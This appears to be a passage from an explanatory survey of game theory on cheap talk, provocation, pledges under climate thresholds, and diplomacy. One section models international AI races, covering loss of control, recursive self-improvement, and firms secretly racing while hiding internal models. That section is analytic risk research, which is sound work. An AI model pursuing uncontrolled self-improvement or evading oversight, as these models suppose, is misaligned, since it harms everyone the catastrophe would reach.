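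An attack that kills people is not cheap talk, though Baliga and Sjöström show that their equilibrium survives if the message's cost to the provocateur isn't too high. But an attack also gives its victims reasons to retaliate apart from what it reveals, so these cases can't show that words alone would have had the same effect. Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada, is closer to the model because it was a symbolic act.

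### When a threatened government backs down

So far, each government has been keener to arm if its rival arms, which makes their actions strategic complements. If a government gains more by arming alone than it loses by being caught unarmed, their actions are strategic substitutes, and some governments back down when they expect their rival to be aggressive.

A provocateur is then powerless. A statement that made B more likely to build would make A less likely to build, and he wants neither outcome. He would therefore always send the message that makes B least likely to build, so B would ignore it.

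A pacifist can now have an effect, by making one side back down while the other builds. Suppose A is fairly tough and would normally build, but would back down if it expected B to build. The pacifist holds a peace rally, from which B learns that A is about to back down. B therefore builds, and A, expecting this, backs down. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Bertrand Russell's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed that the West disarm unilaterally even if that meant giving in to communism.

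The effect appears when the two numbers in the example are swapped, so that a government gains 1 by arming alone and loses 0.05 by being caught unarmed. Without a pacifist, each government builds 47 per cent of the time. With one, A builds 17 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent. The chance that both build falls from 22 to 12 per cent, but so does the chance that neither builds, from 29 to 25 per cent. The pacifist leaves A worse off and B better off.

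Governments often don't know which of these situations they are in. During the Cold War, people disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. Provocation still works if the chance that B will back down is small, but not if it is large.

### Provocation in the laboratory

Khan tested the theory of provocation on another 160 people in Birmingham, using a computer as the provocateur. Each player had one of four costs of choosing the aggressive action. In half the sessions, the computer showed both players in each pair a recommendation based on one player's cost. It recommended aggression if that player had one of the two middle costs and peace otherwise, and both players knew this rule.

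Khan ran the experiment twice, the second time with a larger penalty for being peaceful towards an aggressive partner. Each figure below comes from 40 people.

| | No recommendation: share who were aggressive | Recommendation: share who were aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Second experiment | 27.5% | 37.5% |

Aggression rose both times, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 pairs in each treatment, Khan could have missed a moderate effect.

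The payoffs also gave players little reason to respond to provocation. According to the theory, provocation should turn players with the second-highest cost from peace to aggression. In the first experiment, these players earned 3.5 points against an aggressive partner whichever action they chose, and lost a point by being aggressive towards a peaceful one, so they had no reason to switch. In the second experiment, they could gain only about 10 pence on average by switching if the computer had based its recommendation on their own cost. Khan also suggests that players may have ignored the recommendation, cared about fairness or favoured mutual peace because it had the highest combined payoff.

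*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) reports an experiment in which 200 subjects in Mexico City played a similar game. A subject acting as the third party, either a provocateur or a peacemaker, learned one player's cost and sent both players a one-word message. Provocateurs sent the hawkish message about half the time, although theory predicted about 11 per cent, and their choice had no clear relation to the cost they had seen.

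The messages therefore gave the players no information about each other, but they still changed behaviour. Players were more aggressive after a hawkish message and less so after a dovish one, and a dovish message reduced aggression by about the same amount whoever sent it. Players chose aggression 36 per cent of the time with no third party, 34 per cent with a provocateur and 19 per cent with a peacemaker.

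This is almost the opposite of the theory, in which only the provocateur matters. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as focal points by drawing both players' attention to the same action. The efficient suggestions in Van Huyck's experiment seem to have worked the same way. But the effect may not last, because people who had already played 13 rounds without a third party did not respond significantly to the peacemaker's choice of message.

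### The cost of trusting a false dove

A provocateur does harm by making governments too afraid of each other, but a rival can also do harm by making a government too trusting. A government committed to arming wants its rival to be unarmed, so it will promise restraint if that makes the rival less likely to arm.

In the original payoffs, a government loses 1 if it is caught unarmed and gains 0.05 if it alone arms. If a government with building cost *c* hears such a promise and holds back, then compared with building it gains *c* − 0.05 if the promise is true and loses 1 − *c* if it is false. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of a false promise is below (*c* − 0.05)/0.95.

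| Cost of building | Gain if the promise is true | Loss if it is false | Trust pays if false promises are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 89% |

Suppose 40 per cent of rivals intend to arm and every rival promises restraint. A government with a cost of 0.3 does better on average by building (−0.27) than by trusting the promise (−0.40). If only 10 per cent intend to arm, it does better by trusting (−0.10) than by building (about −0.26). The promise doesn't affect either calculation, because every rival makes it. A government that understands this will trust its rival only if it would have done so without the promise. Only a government that takes the promise at face value is hurt by it, like the receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment who trusted messages too much.

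The limit also depends heavily on the loss from being caught unarmed. If that loss were 10 instead of 1, a government with a building cost of 0.3 should trust a promise only if fewer than 2.5 per cent of such promises are false.

### Leaving the rival in doubt

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that may attack a small one. The small power can try to develop advanced weapons and can refuse to let inspectors see whether it has succeeded. The big power is one of three types. A dove never attacks an unarmed rival, a hawk attacks whether or not its rival is armed, and an opportunist attacks only if it thinks its rival is probably unarmed.

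If inspectors always reveal the truth, the small power will try to arm, because an opportunist would attack a small power shown to be unarmed. If it can keep its capability secret, doubt alone may deter the opportunist, so the small power has less need of real weapons. A small power that has weapons may also want to hide them. There is a small chance that it would share them with terrorists, and revealing them could make the big power suspect this and attack.

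Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove others' doubts because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons may deter its enemies without provoking sanctions or an arms race.

The big power can send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. In one equilibrium, opportunists send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, because they need to know whether the small power is armed. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so they send a conciliatory message to discourage the small power from arming. The tough message gets the big power its inspections, but it also makes the small power certain to try to arm, since the small power can no longer rely on doubt about whether it is armed.

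The conciliatory message works only if hawks posing as doves are rare enough. Suppose a weapons programme costs the small power 10 and succeeds half the time, and that working weapons would reduce the harm from an attack by 50. The programme's expected benefit is then 25 times the chance of an attack, so the small power will refrain only if that chance is below 40 per cent. Hawks must therefore make up less than 40 per cent of hawks and doves combined. The message can reassure if 10 per cent of big powers are hawks and 30 per cent are doves, since hawks are then 25 per cent of the two groups, but not if there are as many hawks as doves. Baliga and Sjöström think hawks may be very rare when the weapons are nuclear, because few governments would attack a state that had them.

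Ambiguity about the small power's weapons can benefit every type of big power if it makes the small power much less likely to arm. The small power may still suffer, because some opportunists will mistakenly attack when knowing about its weapons would have deterred them. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't develop them even under full inspection, the big power gains nothing from the ambiguity.

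## When both sides would lose from a catastrophe

In earlier sections, the rivals could lose only to each other, but some dangers would hurt everyone, whoever caused them. Economists have studied such dangers mainly through climate change. Each country would rather leave the cost of cutting emissions to the others, which makes the problem a prisoners' dilemma with many players. Barrett (2013) showed in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if crossing a known threshold would cause a large enough disaster, the problem becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, the prisoners' dilemma usually returns. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference.

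### What one player's restraint is worth

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory with a game that makes the reason easy to see. Each of ten players can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips represent cuts in emissions. Every chip pays each player €0.05, no matter who bought it. If the group buys fewer than 150 chips, every player also loses €15.

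Without that penalty, a cheap chip would cost €0.10 and return €0.05 to its buyer and €0.50 to the group as a whole. Everyone would be better off if they all bought their cheap chips, but no individual would gain by buying any.

The penalty changes this. If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can bring the total to 150 by spending €6. Buying nothing would save the €6 but lose €0.75 in returns and incur the €15 penalty, so the tenth player buys. If the others buy nothing, the tenth can't reach 150 alone and does best to buy nothing too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and everyone prefers the one that avoids the catastrophe.

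The penalty deters a player from dropping out only if it exceeds the net €5.25 that dropping out saves. With a penalty of €4, the game would still be a prisoners' dilemma, and the group would fail to avoid the catastrophe even though avoiding it is worthwhile for any penalty above €2.50 a head.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual return of €0.05, a player who spends €1 on an expensive chip gets back €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so the players would still like the group to buy all 200, but none of them wants to pay for the expensive ones. Buying only the 100 cheap chips leaves the catastrophe certain.

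When the threshold was known, the 150th chip was worth €15.05 to the person who bought it. The players care just as much about the catastrophe when the threshold is uncertain, but each chip then has only a small chance of being the one that prevents it, so no single chip is worth its price. Uncertainty about the penalty doesn't have this effect, because if the penalty could be anything from €10 to €20, the 150th chip would still save its buyer €15 on average.

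A little uncertainty about the threshold is tolerable. If it could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, each chip in that range is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds €1 only if *R* is below 15.8.

More players make the problem worse, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own restraint. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries face a catastrophe with a known threshold. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would lose at least 50 from it, but the countries can coordinate on avoiding it only if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold could be up to 2 per cent higher or lower, eliminating the risk is still worthwhile for the group at a loss of 55 each, but the countries can coordinate on that only if the loss is 8,703 each.

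In Barrett's model, countries reach the better equilibrium because he assumes they honour any treaty they join, not because they talk. Experiments are needed to find out whether non-binding pledges can have the same effect.

### Pledges in the laboratory

Barrett describes an early experiment of this kind, run by Milinski and colleagues in 2008. In each of ten groups, six students with €40 each had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If the group fell short, each student had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever money they had left. They could see each other's contributions but couldn't communicate. Although everyone stood to gain by reaching the target, only five groups did. Barrett thinks the others almost surely failed mainly because they couldn't communicate.

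In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played the chip game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. Players could communicate only through these numbers, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

| What players did not know | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group purchase | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
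|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

When players didn't know the threshold, they promised slightly more and bought about half as much. Only four of those 20 groups bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. That chance was at most 20 per cent, and none of the four avoided it. Players later said they had chosen their proposals to motivate the others. Some had proposed less than the group's best total of 200 because they thought a lower figure would be more credible.

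Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt applies even when the threshold is known, because a player who plans to buy nothing still earns up to €6.75 from the others' chips. Almost everyone kept their pledge anyway, but two of the 200 people bought far less than they had pledged, and each caused a catastrophe for their whole group.

The experiment can't show how much effect the pledges had, because every group could make them. Fifteen chips each is an obvious way to reach 150, and some groups might have reached it without pledges.

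Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the range within which the threshold could lie. The first and last rows below match the 2012 results, so the new evidence is in the middle three.

| Threshold | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
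| 145 to 155 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 18% | None; one group had a 7% chance |

The theoretical dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips, which falls between the second and third rows, and cooperation collapsed there. Honesty declined more gradually. With a range of 20 chips, more than half the players still kept their pledges, but no group avoided the catastrophe.

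*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and concludes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. When the threshold is uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg would rather change the incentives than rely on fear of catastrophe. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

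### Pledges between unequal players

In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) compared groups with and without pledges in a version of Milinski's game. Groups that missed the target had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. A computer made the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, every player paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. In some groups, players could announce what they intended to contribute after round three and again after round seven.

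| | No pledges: groups that avoided catastrophe | Pledges: groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In total, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges, compared with 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine, so the results suggest that pledges help but don't prove it.

The unequal groups had a harder problem. If everyone paid €20 over the whole game, each player would keep €20. A poor player would gain from this, because paying nothing more would leave only €14 on average. A rich player could expect €20 either way and had no financial reason to help. Barrett, in the commentary *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, argues that pledges worked because rich players were willing to give up their advantage and poor players trusted them to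 do it. Tavoni and colleagues also found that successful groups tended to even out the inequality, with rich players signalling early that they would pay more.

Those pledges had some support that a single costless statement lacks, because the game continued for several rounds and everyone could see whether a rich player who had promised to pay more was doing so.

Talk also affects some people more than others. In another game of this type, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This helped cooperative players persist after setbacks, but committed free riders ignored it.

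### An AI race between two states

If AI development has a threshold beyond which people lose control, nobody seems to know where it is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. The group met at an October 2026 event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Its members' suggestions ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes.

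Barrett's reasoning implies that a danger threshold this vague should do little to restrain anyone. But with only two states in the race, each one's restraint could reduce the danger a great deal. The example below therefore leaves out the threshold and uses the probability of catastrophe directly. Its numbers are invented.

Two states decide at the same time whether to race to build more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 15. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 0 if both hold back, *q* if one races and 4*q*/3 if both race. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

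| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −15 − 100*q* |
| **Race** | 10 − 100*q* | −400*q*/3 |

If the rival holds back, racing brings a gain of 10 but adds *q* to the risk, an expected loss of 100*q*, so racing is worthwhile only if *q* is below 10 per cent. If the rival is already racing, joining in avoids the loss of 15 and adds only *q*/3 to the risk, so it is better than holding back if *q* is below 45 per cent. The next table shows a case from each of the three resulting ranges of *q*.

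| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8% | 0 | 4 | −21 | −8 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 15% | 20% | 0 | −5 | −30 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 60% | 80% | 0 | −50 | −75 | −80 | Holding back is always best |

A shared danger therefore doesn't guarantee a coordination game. At a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe, both states would still race even though they would both lose from it.

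Within the stag-hunt range, the trust a state needs falls quickly as the danger rises. At a risk *q* of 12 per cent, it should hold back only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 15 per cent it needs to be 67 per cent sure, and at 30 per cent only 20 per cent sure. The required confidence drops below one half when *q* passes about 19 per cent, and Acharya and Ramsay found that cooperation can then survive small doubts about the situation without any talk.

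A promise to hold back is not self-signalling in any of the three ranges, because even a state that is going to race wants its rival to believe the promise. That state gets 10 − 100*q* if its rival holds back and −400*q*/3 if its rival races too. It therefore gains 10 + 100*q*/3 from its rival holding back, which is 12 points at a risk of 6 per cent, 15 points at 15 per cent and 30 points at 60 per cent, so it has more reason to want to be believed as the danger grows. The promise is self-committing only in the stag-hunt range, and the laboratory evidence suggests that promises that are self-committing but not self-signalling sometimes work.

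Warnings about the danger have a similar problem. Suppose each state has its own estimate of *q*, and would hold back if its rival persuaded it that the risk was 60 per cent. A state that believes the risk is that high would want to persuade its rival, but so would a state that puts the risk at 6 per cent and intends to race. Both would give the same warning, so the rival would learn nothing from it about the danger or the speaker's plans.

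The rival's best action depends on what the speaker knows, which meets one of the three conditions for informative talk, but another fails because every type of speaker wants the same response. Messages could still be informative in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but only because each government had its own cost of arming. A shared risk is closer to Acharya and Ramsay's model, in which talk had much less effect. A state could do better by giving its rival evidence that the rival could check, but that would be disclosure, not cheap talk.

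### How much danger a second racer adds

The width of the stag-hunt range depends on how much the risks from the two states overlap. If only the overlap changes, the ranges for *q* are as follows.

| Risk if both race | Prisoners' dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*q* | Below 10% | 10% to 15% | Above 15% |
| 4*q*/3 | Below 10% | 10% to 45% | Above 45% |
| *q* | Below 10% | Above 10% | Never |

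In the bottom row, a state whose rival is racing can't reduce the danger at all by holding back, so it may as well race however high the risk is.

Conitzer works through the two extremes with a simpler set of payoffs. Each player gains 1 from starting recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, and each such process does expected damage *r* to both players. Falling behind does no harm in itself. If the damage adds up, each player only has to compare 1 with *r*, whatever the other does. Both start if *r* is below 1, and if *r* is between 1/2 and 1 they end up worse off than if neither had started. If *r* is above 1, neither starts. This is not a stag hunt, because neither player's choice depends on trusting the other.

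If a second process adds no further damage, any *r* above 1 produces a stag hunt. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains no safety by not lighting any. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, but suggests that habit could explain it. People who have always lit small candles expect each other to continue when only large ones are for sale. He thinks AI probably falls between his two extremes.

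Conitzer doesn't model communication, but the payoffs in his stag hunt are unusually favourable to it. A player who starts the process gets 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so a player who plans to start it gains nothing by falsely promising not to. The neutral stag hunt in Clark and colleagues' experiment had the same feature, and two-way messages worked well there. This advantage disappears if a player who starts the process gains even slightly when the other doesn't.

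*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models a race for artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit both sides. The size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys or waits, which the paper calls the "cancellation effect". A greater danger only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The bottom row of the table above is similar once the rival is racing, because the catastrophe is then equally likely whatever the other state does.

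The apparent contradiction with Barrett arises because the models differ on what one player's restraint can achieve. In Barrett's game with a known threshold, the catastrophe happens if one player stops holding back, so fear of it keeps everyone restrained. A player who expects the catastrophe to be equally likely whether or not they hold back has no such reason for restraint. A warning that raised both sides' estimates of the danger could prevent a race in the first case but would have no effect in the second.

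### Is the race a prisoners' dilemma or a matter of trust?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this but point out that it also implies three dangers. A rival might attack to stop the project, losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower would be disastrous, and whoever controlled the system could overthrow their own government.

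In their example, on the reading that fits their description, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state would then hold back if it thought there was more than a one in nine chance that its rival would too. Because this requires so little trust, even a rough agreement should succeed.

The conclusion depends heavily on those payoffs. Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer not to build superintelligence. But in the worked example, each state still prefers to race at a 6 per cent risk of losing 100, even if its rival holds back. To establish that the race is a stag hunt, they would have to show that the danger of racing alone outweighs the prize.

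They describe a public promise as a relatively weak commitment device, because a state that breaks one loses only some credibility, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which they think could work even if it were far from perfect, because little trust is required. Large data centres, for example, are easy to observe from outside. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a less hopeful conclusion about verification too. In its model, verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable.

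In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both sides. They measure that harm relative to the value of a safe win.

Their formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

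The outcome can differ when one side has a lead. Suppose the harm from losing control is three times the value of winning. Evenly matched states would be in a stag hunt, and a promise might help. But if one state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, it will pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will race, because that is its best chance of catching up. Reassurance would therefore change neither state's choice.

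Roussel and colleagues say that diplomatic trust and signals of intention decide what happens in the stag-hunt range. Their model doesn't show how, because it has no messages and both states already know how harmful losing control would be. A state that races in the model does better if its rival pauses, so a promise to pause would face Aumann's objection here too. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding different beliefs about that harm in future work, and they mention a 2026 RAND Corporation model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, that includes beliefs about costs and about how soon general AI will arrive.

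### Talking about progress

States may also want to know how far ahead their rivals are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman considered this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), whose model most later work on AI races builds on. Competing teams choose how much care to take over safety, and taking more care slows them down. Roussel and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead teams to skimp on safety, making a catastrophe more likely. Honest talk about capabilities could therefore do harm. The model also assumes that the harm from a catastrophe never exceeds the value of winning, so it leaves out the cases where teams would fear a catastrophe most.

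In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how states invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's capabilities. In such a race, each state has private information about its own capabilities, and its warnings about the danger would reveal little of that information.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that seeing a rival's progress can make a race safer. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm continually adjusts how fast it develops AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

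A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by *β*. If both firms slow from top speed, 1, to the pace of safety research, *g*, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two amounts are the cutoffs for the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, a race in which both firms always go at top speed is not an equilibrium.

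In the middle range, each firm keeps to the safe pace because it knows the other will start racing if it doesn't, so neither needs to trust the other's promises. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, but AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see new capabilities, which lets a cheating firm build a lead before the other responds. If the disaster risk always stays below the upper cutoff, the firms then keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. During the delay, a firm could announce that its hidden models are no more advanced than agreed, but a firm that was secretly racing would announce the same thing.

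## What gives diplomats' words weight, and what archives show

Diplomats make claims like this all the time, and governments work hard to collect and interpret them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why a rival should usually ignore them. War is wasteful, so two governments that knew each other's strength and willingness to fight could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Each therefore has a reason to reveal what it knows, but also a reason to exaggerate, because it wants the larger share of any settlement.

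Suppose states A and B dispute something worth $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A $20. It would cost B $20 if B is tough and $40 if B is weak, but A doesn't know which it is. War is therefore worth $30 to a tough B and $10 to a weak one. A can seize as much as it likes, and B then either accepts or fights. Seizing $70 is safe, because even a tough B would accept the remaining $30. Seizing $90 works only against a weak B, and against a tough one it starts a war worth $30 to A. If A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B is weak, seizing $90 brings it $75 on average, which is more than the safe $70, so A chooses it and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

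Letting B announce that it is tough doesn't help. A weak B would make the same announcement, because B would keep $30 instead of $10 if A believed the claim. Fearon proved that unless A chooses at random, it will demand the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had said nothing.

In one of his examples, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders expected to hear such warnings whether or not Russia would fight.

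The German chancellor also had something to hide. He avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because the question would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Britain may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

Sometimes a government can't convince a rival that it is strong without putting that strength at risk. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia was almost certain it could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at one in two. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did. It would have gained nothing by simply telling the Russians that its forces were good, and if it had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the advantage that made winning possible.

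Talk between such rivals can work only if a government unwilling to fight has some reason to admit it. The political scientist Anne Sartori makes this point in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on diplomacy. Theorists have proposed several reasons why a government might make that admission.

### A name for honesty

Sartori proposes in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that governments want others to believe them in later disputes. A government caught bluffing loses some credibility, so governments save their threats for the issues they care about most.

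For example, suppose a government's stake in a dispute is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 40, it would fight only for more than 20, and a threat makes its rival back down half the time. If bluffing had no later consequences, every government would make threats, and only half of the threats would be real. Now suppose that others ignore a government caught bluffing for the next five disputes, and that being believed is worth 2 in each. A bluff is then equally likely to win the issue or lose 10, so it is worthwhile only if the issue is worth more than 10. Governments with less at stake stay quiet, and two-thirds of threats are real.

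Sartori applies this to Lyndon Johnson, who in 1968 distinguished between American interests in Berlin and in Czechoslovakia. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia would have made American promises to defend Berlin harder to believe.

In the example, governments with stakes between 10 and 20 still bluff, because the issue is worth more to them than their credibility. Reputation also does little to restrain a government that expects no later disputes, or one whose rival may never discover the lie, as with a secret programme. Some scholars doubt that reputation matters much at all. Daryl Press, for example, argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to its record.

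### The danger of being believed

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. From then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria. According to one Russian diplomat, Russia dropped the idea of declaring war because of this warning.

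Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, asks why Russia believed Germany's warning. Germany spoke in private, so no public audience could punish it for backing down, and it spoke so vaguely that it had hardly staked its reputation. Trager concludes that the warning was informative because it was dangerous to give. It could have led Russia to see Germany as hostile and ally with France, which Germany had fought six years earlier. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk.

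In earlier models, a threatened state could only give in or stand firm. In Trager's model, it can also prepare for war, for example by arming or finding allies, and then attack. The version below puts his numerical example on a scale of 100 and adjusts the range of the defender's war costs so that the payoffs produce the results he reports.

A defender holds 60 of 100 disputed points, and a challenger can seize 20 of them. If they fight, the winner takes all 100. The defender has a 50 per cent chance of winning, or 30 per cent if the challenger has prepared. The defender's cost of war, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 1.5 to 61.5. If the defender makes a threat, 34 per cent of challengers prepare and attack, and the rest back down.

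If the defender says nothing, the challenger seizes the 20 points and leaves it with 40. Fighting an unprepared challenger would then be worth 50 − *c*, so the defender fights only if *c* is below 10. If the defender makes a threat instead, it can expect

0.66 × 60 + 0.34 × (30 − *c*) = 49.8 − 0.34*c*

This is more than 40 if *c* is below about 29, so defenders with costs below 10 make threats they mean, those with costs between 10 and 29 bluff, and those with costs above 29 keep quiet because they are too afraid of provoking an attack.

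| | Before any message | After a threat | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the defender would fight an unprepared challenger | 14% | 31% | 0% |
| Chance that the challenger backs down | – | 66% | 0% |

The threat costs nothing to make, and most threats are bluffs, but it still more than doubles the challenger's estimate of the defender's resolve.

Better information does not necessarily make war less likely. Trager reports that talk lowers the risk of war in his simulations, but the figures in this example imply a slight increase. Without talk, war breaks out in the 14 per cent of cases where the defender is willing to fight. With talk, about 46 per cent of defenders make threats and 34 per cent of challengers respond by attacking, so war breaks out in about 16 per cent of cases.

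Threats convey information in this way only if the rival might react badly to them but probably won't. If preparing for war wouldn't help the challenger, every defender would make threats, so threats would convey nothing. The same happens if the challenger is too likely to back down. If it is too likely to fight, the most determined defenders pretend to be weak so that they can attack before the challenger prepares. Trager's example is Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A warning would probably have led Iraq to strengthen its air defences rather than stop building the reactor. Some wars of this kind are avoidable, because the challenger would have given way if it had known the defender would attack.

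Brian Rathbun, another reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that purely rational states would react this way. A state that receives an outrageous demand could make a counter-offer and keep cooperating on other issues where it benefits. He thinks the mechanism works because people take offence and retaliate even when doing so hurts them. Trager replies that, outraged or not, a state has good reason to look for allies or even strike first if it believes a rival will attack unless it gives up something vital.

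Either way, the mechanism supports threats much better than promises of restraint, because a rival that believes such a promise is likely to relax rather than prepare for war.

Trager's 2017 book, *Diplomacy*, which the roundtable reviews, describes some peaceful messages that carry a risk. A state that offers a compromise gives up the chance to get everything it asked for, and the other side may conclude that the state will concede more. Trager thinks Hitler drew this conclusion from British concessions in 1938. A state can also reveal that it expects a conflict when it offers a third country better terms for an alliance, because that country can take advantage of the state's need. In both cases, though, the state is offering something as well as talking.

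### Punishment at home

In 1994, Fearon suggested that leaders can make threats credible by making them in public. If voters punish leaders who make threats and then back down, a leader who doesn't intend to fight has a reason not to make the threat. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*.

Such a threat is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because making it changes what the leader will lose by backing down. Trager reports Sartori's qualification that models usually treat the punishment as a fixed penalty attached to the message. If voters were players in the model, the punishment would be their response to the message, and the threat would again be cheap talk.

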